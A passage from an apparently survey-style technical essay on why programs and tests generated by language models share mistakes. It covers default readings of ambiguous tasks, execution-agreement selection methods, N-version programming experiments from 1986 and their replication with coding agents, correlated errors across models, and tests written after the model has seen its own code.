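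Models can often produce the interpretations they leave out. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) studied models that translate questions into database queries. When models left out a valid interpretation of an ambiguous question, they could compute it in 49 to 66 percent of cases if asked for it explicitly. Even when a model answered every explicit version correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous question only 12 to 28 percent of the time. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) likewise reports that models asked to list every interpretation give only some of them, typically the most straightforward.

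The same tendency appears when the wording is clear but several answers are valid. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used logic puzzles in which five items each take a different value and the clues leave exactly two, four or six valid solutions. Models favored particular solutions even though they could reach others, and the paper links these defaults to the order in which they search.

Counts of how samples divide between specific readings are rarer. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports one for a HumanEval problem that doesn't say how to treat an empty word. Most of the model's direct attempts at a formal specification took one reading, and a small minority took another plausible one. The model then worked through two different languages, with ten attempts in each. Eight attempts in one language took the minority reading, while all ten in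 the other took the majority reading. This is a single case, but it suggests that a model's default reading can depend on the form it writes in as well as on the task statement.

A program and its tests may not always share a default, even when one model writes both. Python's built-in `round` function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. A program that calls the function will return 2, but a model that works out the expected output by the rule taught in schools will write 3. The program then fails the test, which exposes the choice of rounding rule. Shared misreadings are more likely when a convention comes from the wording of the statement, as with "at most", than from a programming tool.

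Mitsui's experiments used 40 tasks, each with one open choice and two reference programs built to differ only in that choice. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task, 600 sets in all, and 42.7 percent of the sets contained no test that distinguished the two programs. When tests don't distinguish the choices, the number of programs making each choice determines the winner under CODET's score, which favours the default.

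Different models can share defaults too. Mitsui assigned a convention to 36 of the tasks and compared it with what Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did when the task statement didn't specify one. Sonnet 5 departed from the assigned convention on 10 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 11, and nearly all of these tasks were the same. Adding a general written rule, such as that invalid input must raise an error, reversed the default on about 90 percent of them. The models could follow either convention, so the default was a guess about an unstated preference. But the tasks are small functions and a model drafted them, so they may over-represent choices that models readily recognise.

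### How much ambiguity costs, and whether models notice

Fang and colleagues built ClarifyCodeBench from 419 LiveCodeBench problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three pieces of information from each statement without adding or rewriting anything. For each deletion, they wrote a question, such as how to break a tie, and took the answer from the deleted text. The model under test could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, or submit code. If GPT-4o judged that a question matched a prepared one, the model received the answer. Otherwise, the model was told that no such ambiguity existed.

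| Model | Solved with full statement | Solved with deletions, questions allowed | Questions asked per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 |

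Asking about every deletion would have taken about 1.65 questions per task. Most models asked fewer, although they had instructions to ask about any ambiguity they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions missed the deleted information. When a statement lacked two pieces of information, no model asked about both in more than 8 percent of cases. Three models always asked about missing numerical precision, but none asked more than 12.5 percent of the time about missing comparison rules, including rules for ties. These round figures suggest that some types of missing information had only a few examples.

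The losses of 8 to 20 percentage points probably come from both unclear statements and clear ones that the models misread. In two of the paper's examples, the students deleted a helpful reminder, but the remaining text still settled the question. One statement describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. When the students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card, the model wrote a program that starts with an empty stack, even though the description of the 100 cards was still there. In the other example, they removed only a sample showing that the shortest palindrome beginning with ABC is ABCBA. The model's program prints ABCCBA, although the statement still asks for the shortest palindrome.

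Yang and colleagues changed the wording instead. Their benchmark, Orchid, starts from 1,304 tasks in HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote four ambiguous versions of each task statement, each with a different source of ambiguity: a word with several meanings, an unclear grammatical structure, a phrase with several meanings, or a missing detail. Experts checked the 1,312 versions of 328 tasks. Six models released between 2023 and January 2025 then wrote five programs per statement, and Yang and colleagues ran the original tests on them.

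The success rate of a single program fell by an average of 7.22 percentage points. Much of this drop comes from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on every kind of ambiguity in the BigCodeBench tasks. In the published figures, the other five models fell by an average of only about 4 points. Some of the loss also comes from intentions that no reader could guess. One original task is to return the product of the *odd* digits of a number, but the rewritten statement has only "the digits". For 3526 the tests expect 15, while a program that follows the obvious reading of the rewritten statement returns 180.

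The study also compared the five programs that each model wrote for the same statement, counting two programs as conflicting if one passed a test that the other failed. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised the share of conflicting pairs from 14.1 to 28.3 percent for GPT-4 and from 6.8 to 17.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3. More than 70 percent of GPT-4's pairs and 80 percent of DeepSeek-V3's still had identical test results. Some of those pairs may have failed the same test with different outputs, so these figures may overstate how often programs behaved alike. When the programs of five models were compared together, ambiguity raised the share of conflicting pairs from 30.6 to 36.5 percent. Programs from different models thus conflicted more often than programs from most single models, but much of that conflict was present without any added ambiguity.

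Yang and colleagues also asked models directly whether a statement was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged 97 percent of the HumanEval statements that contained an ambiguous word, but only about half of the statements it flagged were ambiguous, so it was also flagging most of the clear ones. But in ClarifyCodeBench, its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question on fewer than a third of the tasks. The form of the request seems to influence whether a model reports ambiguity at least as much as the statement does. Mitsui found a similar pattern. When a model reviewed a statement, its tests and a program together, it named the choice the statement left open in 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the statement alone, it named the choice in all 30, but it listed a median of seven possible problems per review.

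### The claim that wrong programs scatter

UCoder's guarantee, a theorem by Wu and colleagues, assumes that any two wrong programs agree on a test with probability at most p, where p is below 1. It also assumes that the model samples its n programs independently and that at least k of them are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are at least ln(n/k)/(−ln p) tests, the theorem bounds the probability that the largest group of programs contains a wrong one.

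The theorem assumes that wrong programs hardly ever form groups, so it doesn't require the correct programs to outnumber any group of wrong ones. That assumption fails when many programs follow the same attractive but wrong default reading. Suppose 20 of the 128 programs that UCoder samples for a problem are correct, 60 follow the same wrong default, and the other 48 fail in various ways. The largest group then consists of 60 wrong programs, however many tests the model writes.

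The argument still fails if p is an average over all pairs of wrong programs. In about 31 percent of the pairs among the 108 wrong programs, both programs use the default reading. The theorem raises the probability of agreement to the power of the number of tests, and 0.31¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. But two programs with the same reading agree on every test, so at least 31 percent of pairs still agree after 100 tests. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if agreement on one test doesn't make agreement on the next more likely, and a shared reading violates that condition.

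Correct programs may also give different outputs. In the EvilGenie problem that allows any valid pair of numbers, two correct programs can print different pairs, and a test that accepts only one of those pairs will fail the other program. The same happens when a task statement leaves a convention unspecified and programs follow different acceptable ones.

Wu and colleagues support their claim by measuring how varied the sampled code is and how well it runs on the model's own tests. Neither measurement shows that wrong programs behave differently from one another, since programs with very different structures can implement the same reading. Their comparison of selection methods is more informative. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model either on programs from the largest groups or on programs picked at random from those that ran successfully. Training on the largest groups scored higher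 on MBPP (68.8 percent against 65.6) but lower on a version of BigCodeBench (41.3 percent against 45.5). Richter and Papadakis tested more directly whether wrong programs behave differently, and found that on 10 to 16 percent of the original MBPP+ tasks, they all behaved the same way.

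## How often separately generated programs fail together

Engineers studied programs that fail together long before language models wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs run on every input, and a majority vote decides the output. The vote corrects a mistake only if most of the programs avoid it, so the method depends on low failure correlation. Failure correlation is how much more often two programs fail on the same inputs than they would if their errors were independent.

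### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false results. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from a trusted reference program's.

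The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Each shared fault in the first analysis affected programs from both universities, so the shared faults did not come from one university's teaching.

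About half of the faults affected more than one program. One was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The same fault can therefore cause different numbers of failures, depending on the code around it.

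Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity or gaps in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing catches the mistakes peculiar to one program and leaves the common ones. The explanation about testing also applies to generated programs that have passed a few simple tests.

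Knight and Leveson also describe an argument from their time that closely resembles execution agreement. Some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever the versions agreed, because they thought two programs were unlikely to contain identical faults.

### Difficulty alone can make failures coincide

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a simple model. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for the task that fail on x. Now pick an input at random and two programs at random. On that input, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

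P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of θ across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, even separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

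Suppose the task is to count prices that are at most the limit, half of all programs implement "at most" as "below", and no program has any other fault. If one list in ten contains the limit, then θ is 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both fail, if failures were independent | 0.05² | 0.0025 |
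| Variance of θ | 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² | 0.0225 |
| Both fail, in fact | 0.0025 + 0.0225 | 0.025 |

Two programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one fails, the probability that the other also fails is 50 percent instead of 5 percent.

Voting does not help here, because a majority of three programs fails on a given input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is 0.5 when θ is 0.5. The vote therefore fails on 5 percent of the inputs, the same as a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail on only 0.7 percent. If 60 percent of programs misread the task, a vote of three fails on 6.5 percent of the inputs, compared with 6 percent for one program. With more programs voting, the failure rate rises further and approaches 10 percent. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does not raise the average failure rate as long as no input causes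 more than half of the possible programs to fail.

Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs substantially increase the number of programs needed for very high reliability. In one illustration, no input causes more than 10 percent of programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Reaching that rate takes seventeen programs once the differences in difficulty are taken into account.

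The model counts two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ. A test that shares a program's misreading, however, must expect the exact output the program gives. Every program that reads "at most" as "below" gives the same wrong counts, but programs can go wrong in many different ways on an input that is merely hard. An excess of joint failures therefore does not by itself show that the programs share a reading.

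### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random test cases, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on one million inputs.

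| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115.36 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times as often for the students' programs. The 3.7 ratio understates how alike the agents' failures were, because the worst program failed on more inputs than the other 47 combined. Chance overlaps with that program make up roughly 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. For the 13 Pascal programs alone, independence predicts fewer than 3 joint failures, but there were 419.

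Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different agent systems. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of these pairs (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from a single system.

Most of the faulty programs mishandled two of the 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, the smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has radius 5, but their circumcircle has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

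The specification is clear on this point, so using the circumcircle is a mistake in geometry rather than a misreading. An agent could still make the same mistake when writing a test's expected output. Ron and colleagues did not use the agents' own tests to evaluate the programs, so their experiment does not show how often this would happen.

Ron and colleagues considered two other conditions truly ambiguous. Both compare an angle with a threshold near 180 degrees, and the specification leaves open whether to measure the inner or the outer angle. The choice doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function with limited precision, so the two versions can disagree very close to the threshold. Four of the students' programs had a similar problem in 1986 because they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson attributed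 that to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. Whether such a failure is classified as a misreading or a programming error therefore seems to depend on who judges it.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation seems too broad, since they found an ambiguity only in the angle conditions, and most of the failing programs handled the circles incorrectly.

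They also found that voting was clearly useful, even though the programs' failures were far from independent. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs, and the worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

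Voting could not remove the shared mistake. The groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, almost the maximum of 419. There were also 419 joint failures within each of the three languages, so these are probably the same inputs each time, most likely those that expose the circumcircle mistake. If two of the three programs in a group make that mistake, they outvote the third on all of those inputs.

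The experiment covers only one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The problem has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions or discussions of it in training.

### Clear problem statements and twelve models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study. It used 224 contest problems, chosen for precise statements that allow only one correct behaviour, and left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five samples per combination gave 900 programs per problem. The expected outputs in the tests came from human-written solutions.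 The study excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41 percent of the total.

Nogueira and colleagues measured failure correlation by comparing the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If each program fails 3 of 10 tests and the failures are independent, the programs share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, their score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3. A score of 0 indicates independence, and a negative score means that the programs tend to fail on different tests.

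The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest values that a problem allows. Some of this increase occurs because the maximum score rises with the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so the maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the edge cases, which averaged 20.6 per problem. As a share of these maximums, the average score rose only from about 68 to 77 percent. The scores are also calculated as if all tests in a category were equally hard. If some tests are harder than others, Eckhardt and Lee's result implies a positive score even without any shared mistake.

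Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and reported the share of that improvement that voting actually achieved.

| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Any mix | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
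| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have reached about 0.95. Using different models helped most. Changing the prompt hardly mattered, and even asking for an unconventional solution did little to change which tests a program failed. Sampling many programs from one model, as CODET does, is therefore the least favourable case in the table. Even a mix of models achieved less than half of the possible gain, and no pair of models beat the strongest single model.

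Since the problem statements were precise, ambiguity can't be the main reason for these joint failures. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to look for other causes. On one problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, many reserved too much memory and crashed. Faults like these raise the failure correlation between programs, but they can't appear in a test's expected output, which has no running time and no memory to exhaust, so the correlation between programs and tests may well be lower.

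In other cases, the measure did not detect a shared cause. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid are connected. The 34 partly correct programs that Nogueira and colleagues examined failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of inferring connectedness from overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay. Two such programs could fail on different tests and look independent. As with the straight-line fault in 1986, the similarity is visible only in the code.

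*Coding Triangle* reports that, on 200 contest problems, faulty programs by language models resembled one another more than faulty programs by people did, and those from a single model were the most alike. Most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity above 0.8, but this score counts the tests that both programs pass as well as those that both fail. Two programs that each fail a different one of 20 tests have a similarity of 0.8 although they never fail together, so the contrast with human programmers is more informative than the score itself.

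### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The lowest average score for any pair of models, 0.80, was between GPT-OSS, the strongest model in the study, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The highest, 2.40, was between two weak models. Repeated samples from one strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

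On multiple-choice questions, however, different models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 percent on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent and about 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

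The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues check whether two programs fail on the same tests, regardless of what the programs return. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models get wrong and check whether the answers match. Strong models can look less correlated by the first measure and more correlated by the second, as the invented figures below show.

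| Out of 1,000 questions | Two strong models | Two weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by each model | 100 | 500 |
| Both wrong, expected by chance | 10 | 250 |
| Both wrong, in fact | 10 | 400 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9 | 160 |
| Score as in Nogueira and colleagues | 0 | 19 |
| Agreement as in Kim and colleagues | 90% | 40% |

The second measure is closer to what matters for shared misreadings, because it checks whether the wrong answers match. If the result of Kim and colleagues carries over to code, better models will make fewer mistakes, but another model of similar strength will be more likely to repeat the ones that remain. It may not carry over, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, often including one written to be tempting, while a program can usually return many wrong values. Some questions may also have an incorrect official answer,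 in which case accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the standard for grading other models. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Tests that contain a misreading distort programs' scores in the same way.

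More recent models still fail on many of the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 consecutive change requests to real software projects. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed the same 16 percent of the series, and all ten completed another 16 percent. If the agents had failed independently, the expected number of series in either group would have been less than one. Cuadron and Gupta found that particular requests caused the difficulty, and that a stronger model handled more of them, not different ones. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model well, and it suggests that stronger models mostly fail on requests that weaker models also fail. But an agent can fail a request for many reasons, so the result does not show how often two agents wrote the same wrong behaviour.

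### What comparisons between programs leave open about tests

All of these experiments compare programs with programs or answers with answers. Writing a test is a different task because the model has to work out the correct output for one particular input, often without running any code. The model may make an arithmetic error that a program would not, and some faults in programs, such as being too slow, have no counterpart in a test. A misreading of the task statement can affect both the program and the test, but we can't infer how often it does from its frequency in programs alone.

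Pass rates in a large training set offer some indirect evidence. For *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write solutions to about five million programming questions and ten tests for each solution. The pass rates have two peaks, one for solutions that passed all ten tests and one for those that passed none. In a random sample of 500,000, the average pass rate was 72.4 percent. If each test had passed independently with that probability, only about 4 percent of the solutions would have passed all ten tests, and practically none would have failed them all.

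Ahmad and colleagues attribute the upper peak to a "self-consistency bias", meaning that a model that has written a solution is also likely to judge it correct. They attribute the lower peak to wrong tests and to solutions that crash or run too long. Shared misreadings would add to the upper peak, but so would correct solutions with correct tests, and a capable model probably produces many of those. The model may also have seen each solution when it wrote the tests, in which case it could have copied the solution's behaviour into them.

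A model trained on 500,000 of these solutions that passed every test solved 83.1 percent of HumanEval, compared with 80.0 percent after training on solutions that failed every test and 82.9 percent after training on a random sample. The tests evidently carried some information about quality, but the difference may be small because wrong solutions passed, correct solutions failed, or both. Ahmad and colleagues suggest another reason, that filtering by tests also discards unusual questions.

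The tests can also produce two peaks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* examined 261,566 tests written by a larger Qwen model. The average test rejected about 37 percent of the generated programs, but most tests rejected either few of them or nearly all. The paper interprets the first group as easy tests and the second as strict ones. Some of the tests that rejected nearly everything may instead have had wrong expected outputs.

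To measure this directly, researchers would collect a model's wrong programs and have the same model write tests separately, using only the task statement. They would identify the wrong tests using ground-truth outputs, then count how often a wrong test expected exactly what a wrong program returned. Repeating the count with another model's tests would show how much of the agreement is specific to one model. None of the studies above does this. The nearest figures, such as CURE's, are average rates at which wrong programs pass wrong tests, but these mix shared misreadings with chance matches.

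*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well each model's tests catch errors in its own programs and in other models' programs, but only with respect to the choice of test inputs. In its tasks, an update to a programming language or database changes what an existing program returns, and a model must repair the program. Four models chose test inputs before making their repairs, and the expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software. On the 21 tasks for which every model had usable tests, a model's tests were no worse at stopping its own wrong repairs than at stopping those of other models. The strongest model's tests worked best regardless of which model wrote the repair. The comparison is small, and the researchers made it after seeing their other results, but it gives no sign that models avoid inputs that would expose their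 own mistakes. It can't rule out shared misreadings in expected outputs, because the models didn't supply those outputs.

In another experiment by the same team, models wrote whole programs and also stated the outputs they expected. Nine wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b passed the model's own tests. The team then added one test input based on the official notes about the software change, again taking the expected output from the old program, and this test caught eight of the nine. The model's own tests may have lacked an input that exposed the fault, or may have included one but expected the wrong output, and the count of eight doesn't show which. Most other direct evidence concerns tests that a model writes after its program. Konstantinou (2026) found in *On the risk of coding before testing* that the model can then copy the program's faults into its tests.

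## Tests written after the model has seen its own code

When a model writes tests with its faulty program in view, it may take the expected outputs from the program. The program and its tests can then agree on a wrong behaviour even if the model never misread the task statement. A wrong program also passes when the model misreads the statement in the same way while writing the program and the tests separately, but the two problems need different remedies.

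### Copying and independent misreading

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, give a clear example of copying. They showed GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, a function named `find_sum` that returns a + b + 1. Copilot wrote five tests, all of which included the extra 1 in the expected output, such as 4 for the inputs 1 and 2. The name `find_sum` doesn't suggest adding 1, so the expected outputs must have come from the code.

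In the price task, a model might interpret "at most" correctly but type `<` instead of `<=`. If it writes a test from the statement alone, the test expects 4 for the prices [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 9, and the program fails because it returns 2. If the model looks at the program first, it may write 2 as the expected answer. A model that takes "at most" to mean "below" will write 2 whether or not it has seen the program.

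Isolating the test writer means giving it the task statement but not the program. This prevents it from copying the program's behaviour, but it can still misread the statement. Suppose a model misreads "at most" as "less than" in 30 percent of its attempts, but when it sees a program that uses `<`, it writes tests that match that program 80 percent of the time. Isolation then cuts the share of tests that accept the wrong program from 80 to 30 percent. Isolation would not help if the model always misread the phrase.

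Eckhardt and Lee's point about uneven difficulty across inputs also applies across tasks. If a model misreads half of its tasks 60 percent of the time and never misreads the other half, its average misreading rate is again 30 percent. But when it misreads a task while writing the code, an isolated test shares the misreading 60 percent of the time.

### Tests from the statement compared with tests from the code

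Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Influence of Source Code on Test Case Generation* that 80 percent of generated HumanEval tests were correct when the prompt contained the task statement and a correct program, compared with 57 percent when the program was incorrect. Konstantinou's team studied programs and tests from the same model, so the model could both copy errors from the program into the tests and independently misread the task when writing them.

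The team used HumanEval+, BigCodeBench and the 974 problems of MBPP. Five models each wrote ten programs per task: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team discarded programs that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, it kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests. The faults in the experiment were therefore well hidden, and ordinary faulty programs would probably be easier to catch.

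The model then wrote tests under two conditions. In one, it saw only the task statement, in a new conversation. In the other, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the request for a program and the faulty program as the model's reply. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference program. Tests written from the statement alone detected 25 percent of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14 percent.

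The table shows how many percentage points each model lost in three of the conditions where it could see the code, compared with the tests it wrote from the statement alone.

| Model | Code in the same conversation | Statement and code in a fresh prompt | Code, with self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 16.7 |
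| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

Adding the statement to the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Showing the statement without the code raised detection by another 13.2 points. When the models had both, they evidently relied on the code and made little use of the statement, although they could in principle have compared the two and noticed the fault.

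The gap remained when Konstantinou's team had the models summarise the code before testing it, reason step by step about the expected behaviour, or check their finished tests against a series of verification questions. All three methods scored roughly 13 to 16 points below testing from the statement alone. The number of tests doesn't explain this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification and 4,374 from the statement alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Code coverage doesn't seem to explain it either, since tests from the statement alone executed 96 to 99 percent of the lines, about as many as the others.

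The advantage also held when the statements were worse. For MBPP, the team gave the test writer versions of the statements with missing details, vaguer words, or altered syntax and formatting. Tests from these versions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests from the original statement together with the code. For some models, they also detected more than tests from the original statement alone.

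The team changed the statements only for the test writer and kept the same faulty programs. The result therefore shows that a vague description is a better guide than a faulty program, but not how much harm a vague statement does when both the program and the tests are generated from it. The team suggests that both may then reflect the same wrong interpretation, which is plausible given the defaults described earlier, but the experiment did not measure this.

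### What the undetected faults contain

Even without seeing the code, the models missed 75 percent of the faults. That figure combines wrong expected outputs with inputs that never reach the fault, so it doesn't estimate how often a program and its tests share a misreading. The team kept the programs that failed the fewest tests, which makes inputs that miss the fault especially likely.

Distinguishing between triggering a fault and detecting it can separate these causes. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program return something different from the reference program, regardless of the test's expected output. It detects the fault if its expected output is also correct. The table applies this distinction to the program with `<`.

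| Prices and limit | Expected output in the test | Fault triggered? | Fault detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 8 | 2 | No | No |
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 9 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 9 | 2 | Yes | No, the faulty program passes |
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 9 | 5 | Yes | No, both programs fail |

Konstantinou's team found that tests written from the task statement alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Better inputs would have raised the triggering rates too, so the team suspects that seeing the code led the models to write worse expected outputs. The team did not check the expected outputs directly, but it is hard to see another explanation.

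If tests trigger T percent of the faults and detect D percent, then no input triggered 100 − T percent of the faults, and T − D percent were triggered only by tests that lacked the right expected output. T − D is not the rate of shared misreadings, because it also includes arithmetic errors and other slips. To get closer to that rate, researchers would have to count the isolated tests that expect exactly the faulty program's output, as in the third row of the table.

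Konstantinou's team reports its triggering rates only in a bar chart. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, give exact figures for a related experiment with the same five models. They collected 6,066 faulty programs, some written from deliberately defective statements, and again kept the hardest fault for each task and model. The models could see the faulty code when they wrote the tests.

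| Benchmark | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Triggered but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31.6% | 3.2% | 28.4% |
| MBPP | 37.6% | 2.7% | 34.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.3% | 4.3% | 58.0% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 53.2% | 8.0% | 45.2% |

Most of the undetected faults on HumanEval+ and MBPP were missed because no test used an input that reached them, while most of those on BigCodeBench were missed because the tests' expected outputs were wrong. On all four benchmarks, when a test did reach a fault, its expected output was nearly always wrong.

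Hamidi and colleagues then prevented direct copying by hiding the code. They gave the model the inputs that had triggered a fault and had it write the expected outputs from the task statement. This comes close to measuring independent misreading, because every input is already known to trigger a fault. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, detection rose from 1 to 28.6 percent. But the original tests in that case had triggered 77 percent of the faults. So even with the code hidden, the model failed to supply the right output for roughly half of all the faults, despite having inputs that triggered them.

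These numbers are uncertain because some of the wrong outputs may have matched neither program, and some of the "right" outputs may be arbitrary conventions of the reference program. The improvement also appeared only in test suites sampled to catch small artificial changes to the code. For suites sampled by how much code they run, detection was identical before and after. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because only the expected outputs had changed, but a changed expected output should affect detection in any suite.

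A test writer may also lack the information it needs. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, used eight small tasks whose short statements leave out rules for unusual inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from these statements, and 30 were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing any of the programs.

| What the test writer received | Wrong programs caught, out of 30 |
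|---|---|
| Short statement | 0 |
| Short statement and advice to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| Full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
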